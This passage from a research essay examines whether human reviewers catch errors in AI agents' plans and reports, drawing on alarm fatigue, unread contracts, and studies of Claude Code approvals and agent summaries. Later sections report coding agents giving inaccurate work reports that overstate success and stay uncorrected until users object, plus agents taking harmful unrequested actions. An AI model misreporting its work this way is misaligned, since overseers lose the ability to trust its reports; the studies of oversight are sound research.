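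The results mostly supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Among six newly introduced reminders, acceptance peaked early and then dropped only for the flu vaccination reminder, and many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

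If each additional reminder cut the acceptance rate by 30%, adding reminders could reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With six reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 20% × 0.7³, or about 7%, and the clinician would accept about 0.4 per visit.

That calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop. The study compared averages across clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have had more patients for whom the advice was unsuitable. An earlier review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

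The evidence against habituation is also limited. Six is a small number of reminders, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year, so they may already have been used to reminders of every kind. In another study cited in the paper, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Learned distrust could explain the effect of repeated reminders just as well as overload could. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% after accepting the first one. They may have learned that repeats were useless, or they may have been sticking to a sound decision, such as dismissing another vaccine reminder because the patient had already refused the vaccine.

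### Browser security warnings

Most people who see web browsers' warnings about dangerous sites have no training in security. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's.

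People therefore don't ignore all warnings once they are used to seeing them. Learned distrust may explain part of the difference, because badly configured but harmless sites trigger many of the warnings about insecure connections. The gap between the two browsers suggests that design or differences between their users also matter.

Laboratory evidence for habituation is more direct. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, but dropped less for warnings that changed their appearance. Distrust is a poor explanation for this result, since people had little chance to learn whether the warnings were accurate. However, less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean that someone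 will miss a danger.

### What happened when hospitals removed alarms

Hospitals can remove many alarms without obvious harm. Philips, which sells patient monitors, reports in *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) that Pater and colleagues reduced initial alarm notifications at one children's hospital from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, with no change in safety outcomes. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a study in which adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% cut alarms that needed no action by 43% without compromising safety.

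These studies found no change in safety, but they could have missed one because medical emergencies are rare. If a unit normally has five a year, a rise to seven could easily be chance. The studies also didn't find that removing useless alarms made patients safer, as it should if alarm fatigue harms them.

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units did find a benefit from warning doctors only about high-risk drug combinations. The units adopted this system in random order, and their patients then received 12% fewer of these combinations, after adjustment for other factors. Doctors also monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid such a combination, and patients had shorter stays, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024). However, only five of the units had used drug-interaction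 alerts before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from giving the other four their first alerts.

A lower override rate would not have been enough to show this benefit, because the rate can fall without anyone paying more attention. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before their hospital removed irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. If there were originally 1,000 alerts, pharmacists would have overridden 930 and accepted 70. If the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, pharmacists would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%, and still accept the same 70.

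### Approving an AI agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of approval fatigue, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Both figures are approval rates, which don't show how carefully people checked. If 70 of 1,000 requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would refuse those 70 and approve 93%. A reviewer who refused 70 at random would also approve 93%, but would stop only about five of the bad requests. Probably far fewer than 7% of an agent's requests are dangerous. Users also refuse harmless commands when they want something done another way, so the refusals may have little to do with safety.

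To tell the two reviewers apart, someone would have to judge a sample of approved and refused requests without knowing the user's decisions. Response times would also help, since a person who approves a long command in half a second hasn't read it. The increase from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that Claude made fewer bad requests, or that the mix of requests changed.

The most direct evidence comes from a study done for Anthropic. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The detection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

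Approval fatigue would produce that decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked faster than the others from the start. Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, or they may not have understood the commands.

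Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. If they refused 3% of them, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse permission requests in general, a detection rate of 5% late in a session would be barely better than refusing at random.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. People protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, *auto mode*, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised detection by 0.6 percentage points.

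Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Also, an AI model graded the harm.

An automatic check could also make human review more useful by sending people only the suspicious requests, as the Dutch hospitals did with drug alerts. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If a check with those error rates screened 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, it would flag about eight, half of which would be dangerous. The user would have much less to read and a good reason to take each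 request seriously, but about one dangerous request would go ahead without the user seeing it.

People who tire of requests may also switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The approval rate doesn't include the requests these users no longer see. They may be overwhelmed, like the hospital staff who turned off alarms, or they may have decided that the risk was small.

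### Permission to use personal data

Agents also need permission to use people's data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had 205 people train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding what it could share in areas such as health and finance. People often gave it too much permission or too little. They made these mistakes even though the study was designed to get them to think about their choices, so reducing the number of requests may not prevent such mistakes alone.

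The researchers also built a model that predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which could spare users many requests. But an accurate prediction can repeat a poor decision. If someone routinely shares more than they need to, a model that imitates them will do the same, and they will no longer get the request that might have made them reconsider.

### How much of this applies to long reports?

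Alarms are short and frequent and usually don't require action, while a long report is a single demanding document that may be mostly right. Someone who ignores an alarm has at least been warned, but a reviewer usually finds nothing in a report that indicates which page is wrong.

Habituation to an identical signal is mainly a problem with frequent requests, because the text of a report changes each time. Boilerplate is an exception. If every weekly report opens with the same five caveats, reviewers will probably start to skip them, as clinicians did with repeated reminders, and may miss a sixth caveat when one is added.

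The effects of experience with alarms probably carry over better to reviewing AI reports. Nurses learn that most alarms need no action, and reviewers can learn that an AI system's reports are usually sound. In both cases, checking rarely turns up a problem, so people check less. For reports, this decline would depend on how many the reviewer has approved before, and it could happen even if each was only a page long. Software that marks risky passages within a document is closer to an ordinary alarm, because reviewers can learn to distrust the marks if most of the marked passages turn out to be fine.

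Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. A plan usually takes longer to read than a single command, so extra reading doesn't by itself lead to automatic approval. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a high rejection rate doesn't prove that they find the errors. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people distrusted flawed plans no more often than good ones.

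The hospital trials don't justify cutting long reports. Hospitals removed alarms that seldom required action, and doctors could still examine the patient, whereas cutting pages from a migration plan might remove the only evidence of an error. Alarm research also doesn't address a lack of reading time. The Claude Code testers could have read each command in seconds, but a manager with a forty-page plan may be alert and still run out of time. Splitting the plan into forty approvals could help the manager find the right page, but it could also cause approval fatigue.

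## What does research on unread disclosures show about long documents?

Online contracts and privacy policies resemble a forty-page AI-written plan more closely than hospital alarms do. Like the plan, they are long and mostly harmless, and a person can agree to the whole document with one click. Researchers who tracked people's behavior found that almost nobody read these documents. But consumers have less reason to read than reviewers do, so the findings are a poor basis for predicting how often reviewers will skip a report.

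### How many people open the document

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) used browsing records to follow 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

Even that may be too high, because in a 2009 draft based on a smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who had the licence open for more than a second as a reader. But they left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, so the result covers only licences that people had to look for.

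Making a software licence easier to find doesn't seem to help much. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2012) found that people were hardly more likely to read a licence when the seller displayed it more prominently, and that those who did read it were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were one-sided.

Shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the software was free, perhaps because they were suspicious. When the company was well known, they may have relied on its reputation.

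### A contract that asks for a kidney

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network whose terms of service required users to give up their first-born child. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with people aged 50 and over, using terms that required a kidney instead. In both experiments, people could skip the privacy policy but had to open the terms.

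| | Students | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 78% |
| Average time on the privacy policy, if opened | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83% |
| Didn't mention the absurd clause as a concern | 98% | 99% |

The absurd clause works like a seeded error, but the detection rate is hard to estimate. In the older group, 83 people (17%) rejected the terms, and only four mentioned the kidney. Some of the others may have noticed it without writing it down. But people who rejected the terms didn't spend significantly longer on them than people who accepted, so many may have refused without reading. The share who caught the clause and refused because of it is therefore at most 17% and could be under 1%. Everyone's terms contained the clause, so the experiment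 didn't measure how many people would have rejected normal terms.

The participants also had little to lose. The researchers had told them they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. Some may have noticed the clause and taken it as a joke.

People's accounts of their reading were unreliable. In a separate part of the same survey, the older participants reported spending an average of more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up. Yet half of those who opened NameDrop's policy closed it within 24 seconds. An organisation that asks reviewers how long they spend on each report could get equally misleading answers.

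Length was only one of the reasons people gave for not reading. Some called the policies confusing or boring, and many wanted to get into the site. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner with the same title as the student study, Obar (2016) argued that people see these documents as an obstacle to what they came to do, so making them shorter or simpler wouldn't be enough. A manager who needs an AI agent to start work this afternoon may see its plan the same way.

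### Reading time hardly grows with length

People seem to spend roughly the same time on a document whether it is long or short. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a 2016 experiment by Steinfeld in which people looked at a 451-word privacy statement for close to a minute. The older NameDrop participants averaged 81 seconds on terms of 4,741 words. The terms were more than ten times as long as the privacy statement, but people spent only about a third more time on them. At 238 words a minute, people had time to read about half of the privacy statement and 7% of the terms.

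These were different people doing different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if reviewers also give every report about the same time, doubling a report's length will nearly halve the share they read.

Reading everything properly would take an enormous amount of time. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), measured the policies of 75 popular websites. The median was 2,514 words, or about ten minutes' reading. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, which gives

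1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year,

or 40 minutes a day. Their low and high estimates were 181 and 304 hours. The number of sites is a rough extrapolation from weekly and monthly figures, and the web has changed a great deal since then. Still, even a quarter of that time would be more than most people could be expected to spend.

McDonald and Cranor also tested whether people could save time by looking only for what they needed. They asked 212 people multiple-choice questions about a policy, such as whether it let the company put them on a marketing list, and discarded 44 implausible results. For policies of about 2,500 words, people typically took 23 or 24 minutes to answer five questions, more than twice the estimated time for reading the whole policy once. Checking a few points can take longer than reading the whole document because people have to search for each answer and make sure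 they have understood it. Review times based on reading speed alone will probably be too short.

### Professional readers

Financial analysts are closer to reviewers than shoppers are, since reading long documents is part of their job. In 2008, the accounting researcher Feng Li found that US companies with lower profits tended to file annual reports that were longer and harder to read. Managers may have been hiding bad news in the extra text, but this is a correlation, and a loss usually takes more explaining than a profit.

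In 2011, Reuven Lehavy, Li and Kenneth Merkley found that companies with less readable reports attracted more analysts, whose profit forecasts were less accurate and differed more from one another. Brian Miller found in 2010 that small investors traded less when reports were longer and less readable. These findings are also correlations. A complicated business needs a complicated report, and its profits are hard to predict however clear the report is, so a shorter report might not have made the forecasts more accurate.

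Even experts can't always understand a difficult text. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) describes a hearing at which the chief justice of New Jersey's supreme court said of an insurance policy, "I don't know what it means. I am stumped." The chief justice had presumably read the passage. More time would help a reviewer in that position only if they used it to ask someone what the text meant.

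### When information piles up faster than attention

*Mandated disclosure* is a legal requirement that one party to a transaction give the other information for making a decision, such as the interest rate on a loan or the risks of an operation. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that it regularly fails for two separate reasons connected with quantity. *Overload* means a single document contains too much. *Accumulation* means people receive too many documents, even if each one is manageable.

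They illustrate accumulation with a fictional consumer called Chris, who reads every disclosure in an ordinary day. Chris reads the warnings on a vitamin bottle and the toaster's cord, then a towing company's charges, two websites' terms and a two-page form about a flu shot. In the evening, Chris sits down with the papers for refinancing the house and falls asleep. The most important decision of the day gets the least attention because so many trivial documents came first.

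Improving one document does little to reduce the total amount people are given to read. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) gives the example of a US mortgage form that regulators redesigned and that did well in their tests. Borrowers get it in a stack of at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed 100 pages, and no single agency has the power to shrink the stack. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to common land on which every lawmaker grazes sheep. Each new disclosure uses up some attention, and its author doesn't consider that this leaves less for all the others.

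The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose five teams each set up an AI agent that sends the same manager a 2,400-word report every day. Each report takes ten minutes to read, which seems reasonable to the team, but together they take 50 minutes. If the manager has only 20 minutes, at least three-fifths of the text will go unread. No team will have done anything obviously wrong, so someone would have to be responsible for the total reading time.

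Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that plain language can solve the problem. Technical terms express complicated ideas in a few words, so a writer who avoids them has to use many more, which can make the simpler text longer.

Many critics accept much of this evidence but reject the conclusion. Schwarcz (2024), in *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium Part IX*, agrees that disclosure has repeatedly failed in complex and unfamiliar settings, but finds Ben-Shahar and Schneider too pessimistic about its potential. Bubb, in *TMI?*, wants researchers to test which disclosures work instead of presuming that they all fail. The economist Ginger Zhe Jin, writing in The Regulatory Review, points to successes in some areas and argues that the failures don't justify giving up on disclosure altogether.

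Ben-Shahar and Schneider replied in *Response to Disclosurites* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that disclosure's successes are few and modest. For example, people order slightly less from a menu that lists calories but then eat more between meals. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also stressed that they do not oppose information itself, since people readily use information they want.

Bubb's position seems the most useful for AI outputs. Evidence that most disclosures fail is a good reason to doubt that a long report will inform its reader, but an organisation can test its reports with its own reviewers.

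### Can a few careful readers protect the rest?

A document may serve its purpose even if most people don't read it. According to Bakos and colleagues, Schwartz and Wilde argued in 1979 that a minority of careful buyers can protect everyone else. If a seller can't tell which buyers read the contract, it has to offer everybody terms good enough to keep the buyers who do.

The size of the minority matters. Suppose a seller makes $50 on each sale, and a fair term, such as free support, would cost it $2 per customer. If a share *q* of buyers read the contract and all of them refuse to buy without that term, leaving it out loses the seller an average of $50 × *q* per shopper. Offering the term pays only if

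50*q* > 2, or *q* > 4%.

If only 0.2% of shoppers read the contract, the seller loses 10 cents per shopper by leaving the term out but saves almost $2. Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation using estimated costs of maintenance and support. They found that sellers would do better to lose every informed buyer than to provide these services, probably even with ten or a hundred times as many readers. Sellers may still offer fair terms for other reasons, such as reputation.

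Intermediaries are a more promising form of protection, because a journalist or consumer group can read a contract once and warn thousands of people. Ben-Shahar accepts that intermediaries help in some markets, but argues that they mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't need it for their work. That seems too strong for financial analysts, who get much of their information from reports that the law requires companies to publish.

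### When human review makes a bad system acceptable

An unread document can do harm by making an arrangement look fair. In *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the law professor Lauren Willis argues that ineffective disclosure is a symptom of a deeper failure to regulate companies. According to a summary of Willis's argument in *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the law lets companies use disclosure to bind people to terms that nobody would expect.

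*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes a similar argument about human review. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also found that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because people assume that a human reviewer will catch the mistakes.

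The second flaw can lead to more wrong decisions even when reviewers catch errors. Suppose an agency's staff get 5% of decisions wrong, and an algorithm would get 10% wrong. The agency wouldn't normally adopt the algorithm, but does so because it believes human reviewers will catch nearly all of its errors. If they actually catch 40%, then 6% of decisions will be wrong, up from 5%. A test of the reviewers alone would show only that they were preventing many mistakes.

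Human review can also shift blame from the people who chose or built a system to the person who used it. Green gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a faulty facial recognition match, where the blame fell on frontline staff. Those staff may have had little chance to do better. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

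Human review can sometimes improve, as it did when the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got feedback on their work. One could therefore argue that organisations should improve review instead of relying on it less, though Green doubts that this would be enough.

A manager who may be blamed for an error has a good reason to look for it, but that doesn't give them more time if they have only ten minutes to review forty pages.

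Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. The agency could still use human review, but it would need to know what share of errors the reviewers catch before relying on them. A company could apply the same rule to an AI agent without a public vote.

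### How a reviewer differs from a consumer

Consumers often have good reasons not to read contracts. They usually can't negotiate the terms, most of the dangers never materialise, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce outrageous terms. But a court may be unable to undo the harm from a reviewer's mistake, such as a deleted database.

A reviewer is also paid to read, can refuse to approve, and may have to answer for the result. These differences should make reviewers more likely to read than software shoppers, of whom only one or two in 1,000 open the licence. But these advantages can be mostly nominal. An employee whose boss treats every refusal as a delay is in much the same position as a consumer who must accept the terms to use the service.

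A reviewer of AI output is in one respect worse off than a person accepting a contract, because there may be no other reader to catch a problem. Suppose each person who accepts a contract has a 0.2% chance of opening it, independently of the others. Among 1,000 people, the chance that at least one opens it is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, and that person may warn the rest. But an AI agent's plan for moving one company's customer records may have only one reader, a manager. Even if that manager reads half of all such plans carefully, the other half go ahead unread.

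Intermediaries can't easily fill this gap. A testing organisation could find that an AI agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its plans, which would help a company decide whether to use it. But the company still wouldn't know which plans contain the mistakes, because each plan is new. If only one person will see an output, the company has to give that person enough time to read the parts where an error would do serious damage, or treat the output as unreviewed.

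## Do summaries help reviewers find errors?

Experiments so far show more clearly that summaries save time than that they help people catch errors. Links from a summary to its evidence have had the best results, but only with short documents. A summary could lead a manager with ten minutes to the parts of a forty-page plan where an error would do serious damage, but if it left those parts out, the manager might see no need to read further.

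### Checking an agent that uses a web browser

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse websites, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent's record of its work contained its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Nine of the 12 participants complained that this record was wordy, repetitive or hard to follow.

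Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

These results don't show how often people noticed errors, because a person can notice an error and fail to fix it, or decide that it doesn't matter. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough.

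More careful reading wouldn't have caught every error. One participant ordered garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. The agent's record listed three items in the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The second study tested three kinds of summary:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots;
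- a list of the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and of the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, and they could always consult the full record. The last column of the table can be calculated from the published averages.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers not accepted | Average time per answer | Errors found per hour |
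|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 8% | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| Text with links | 52% | 17% | 6.5 minutes | 3.2 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 0% | 8.7 minutes | 2.9 |

People using the list had the highest detection rate but took the longest, so they found no more errors per hour than those using the linked text. A company that has to decide on every output might still prefer the list if it can spend two more minutes on each.

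The ranking is uncertain because each kind of summary came with different tasks, and the tasks for the list may have been easier. Each kind also had only 23 judgments of wrong answers. Even if the tasks were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 39% and 65% about 8% of the time.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But a flowchart shows only that a step took place, and the error is often in how the agent carried it out. For example, a box that reads "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

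A process that looks reasonable is weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should lower their estimate of the chance of an error only from 30% to about 28%.

Visible evidence can mislead reviewers in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Some people also didn't open all the screenshots offered as evidence for a claim.

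Because the list left out the process, people using it found it hard to see how its items fitted together. They consulted the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the linked text. This may be one reason the list took longer. It may also have helped them find errors. If so, the list's higher detection rate was partly due to the full record.

Participants liked the full record least overall, but those who were asked rated it best for checking an answer. One participant ranked the list first because it showed what the agent could not find.

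### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

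| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after recognising an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% with the ordinary record to 77% with the new interface. The counts in the table follow from their published figures. With the new interface, people made 37 correct judgments, accepting all 24 right answers and recognising 13 errors. With the ordinary record, they made 35 correct judgments, accepting 22 right answers and again recognising 13 errors. The whole improvement therefore came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

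With the new interface, people were more confident about the errors they missed than about those they caught. A company that rechecked only the outputs its reviewers felt unsure about would therefore tend to overlook the ones with missed errors. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the experiment with coding agents.

The green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One participant trusted that the agent had searched thoroughly because this was impossible to check.

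With only 24 wrong answers for each interface, the study could have missed a real improvement or decline. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The researchers wrote the lists and marked the evidence by hand, so an automatic version might do worse.

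### How much of its work an agent reports

Most reviewers get the agent's self-report, not a hand-made list. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who found that coding agents' reports covered about one action in eleven, calculated four measures from the types of step in each plan, action log and report:

- *omission*, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to;
- *recoverability*, how well an AI model can reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone;
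- *divergence*, the share of planned steps that don't appear in the log in the planned order;
- *repair*, the share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads the file, changes it, reads it again and stops, but reports that it read the file, changed it and ran the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. The plan contains all three steps in the report and the log contains two, so

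repair = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

A positive number means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

Repair was zero in the median session, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair rose by an estimated 0.77 as divergence from the plan went from zero to one. Short logs could explain part of that link, because they are unlikely to contain many steps from either the plan or the report. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report reduced the estimate only slightly, to 0.73. Recoverability averaged only 0.20 on a scale from zero to one, and was no better when agents kept to their plans.

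The omission figure overstates the problem. A good summary should leave out most actions, because reviewers don't need to know that the agent opened the same file twice to decide whether to accept a change. The method also counted at most one action for each claim, so even an accurate claim such as "I updated all twelve files" would count as covering one action. A typical report, with four claims about 59 actions, would therefore be scored as omitting at least 93% of them.

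A more useful measure would be the share of important actions left out of a report, meaning actions that should change the reviewer's decision. The study doesn't measure this. Its closest evidence is that omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### How often agents' reports are wrong

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the reports had no support in the log. They used simple matching rules where they could and had an AI model judge the remaining claims. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The verdicts failed this check, as the model and the human coder agreed on only 56% of the claims. Their agreement score was 0.19, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model accepted 66 of the 99 claims, while the human coder accepted 36.

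The researchers therefore concluded only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than their estimate of 35%. A company that has an AI model check its agents' reports could get similarly lenient verdicts. The human coder rejected, for example, a claim that the agent had created a pull request, because the log showed only that it had looked at test results and files.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) relied on human judgment in a later study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success.

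In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged. A reviewer who only confirmed that the tests had passed would not have found this mistake.

Not every false claim is a material error, so the 37% is not the share of outputs a reviewer should have stopped. In another case, for example, the agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10.

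Agents may not correct inaccurate reports unless someone objects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied many kinds of problems between developers and coding agents, including inaccurate reports. In 91% of the cases where they visibly resolved a problem, the developer had to push back explicitly.

### What AI summaries of documents leave out

Medical records provide some of the best evidence on omissions, because doctors know what a summary should contain. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' notes. They reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

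The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few notes at once, but it also left out information from notes it had received. The true number of omissions may be higher, since a reader can check a false statement against the record but has to know a fact to notice that it's missing.

Omissions don't always outnumber inventions by so much. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier test of GPT-4, 47% of its summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had invented details. Some of the inventions arose because the test used redacted notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which describes the test, lists 15 cases where the model filled in redacted text.

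Newer models still leave important information out of summaries. Lin and colleagues trained a tool on thousands of summaries written by doctors to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would include. They then used it to list sentences of this kind that were missing from 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two doctors reviewed up to ten of the listed sentences per summary, and at least one of them judged an average of 5.6 per summary to be clinically meaningful omissions. The figure would be lower if both doctors had to agree, but it also excludes any omissions beyond the sentences they reviewed.

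A summary can also keep a finding but drop its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts, looking for changes such as turning "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". The odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies didn't help, and in one comparison nearly doubled the odds.

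The ten models varied a great deal. Claude's summaries were not significantly broader than the original abstracts, while Llama 3.3's usually were. All of these models are now old, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) still found that human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source than AI summaries when these qualities were judged separately from fluency.

The same change could matter in a migration plan. If "the transfer worked with 500 test records" becomes "the transfer works", the manager no longer has a reason to ask about the other two million records.

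### How an assumption disappears

Suppose an agent plans to back up a company's customer records on 1 May, delete the old database on 3 May and test the backup on 5 May. The plan is safe only if the backup works, and nobody will know that until two days after the deletion. A fluent summary might read:

> The plan moves all customer records to the new supplier in sixty steps. It includes a full backup and a test of that backup, removes the old database promptly to avoid paying twice, and stays within budget.

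Every statement is true. The summary even mentions the backup and the test, which makes the plan sound careful, but it leaves out the order of events. A list of requirements and assumptions would look more like this:

| Requirement or assumption | Status | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: all records reach the new supplier | In the plan | 8 |
| Requirement: the cost stays within budget | In the plan | 4 |
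| Requirement: a tested backup exists before any deletion | Not met: deletion on 3 May, test on 5 May | 12, 31 |
| Assumption: the untested backup will work | Unknown until 5 May | 12 |

A missing fact is easy to overlook in a paragraph, but it stands out in a list where every requirement needs a status.

The list fails if its author doesn't recognise the problem. Suppose the manager reads only the list, and catches 80% of dangerous assumptions that are on it and none that aren't. If a share *a* of dangerous assumptions make it onto the list, then

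detection rate = 0.8*a*.

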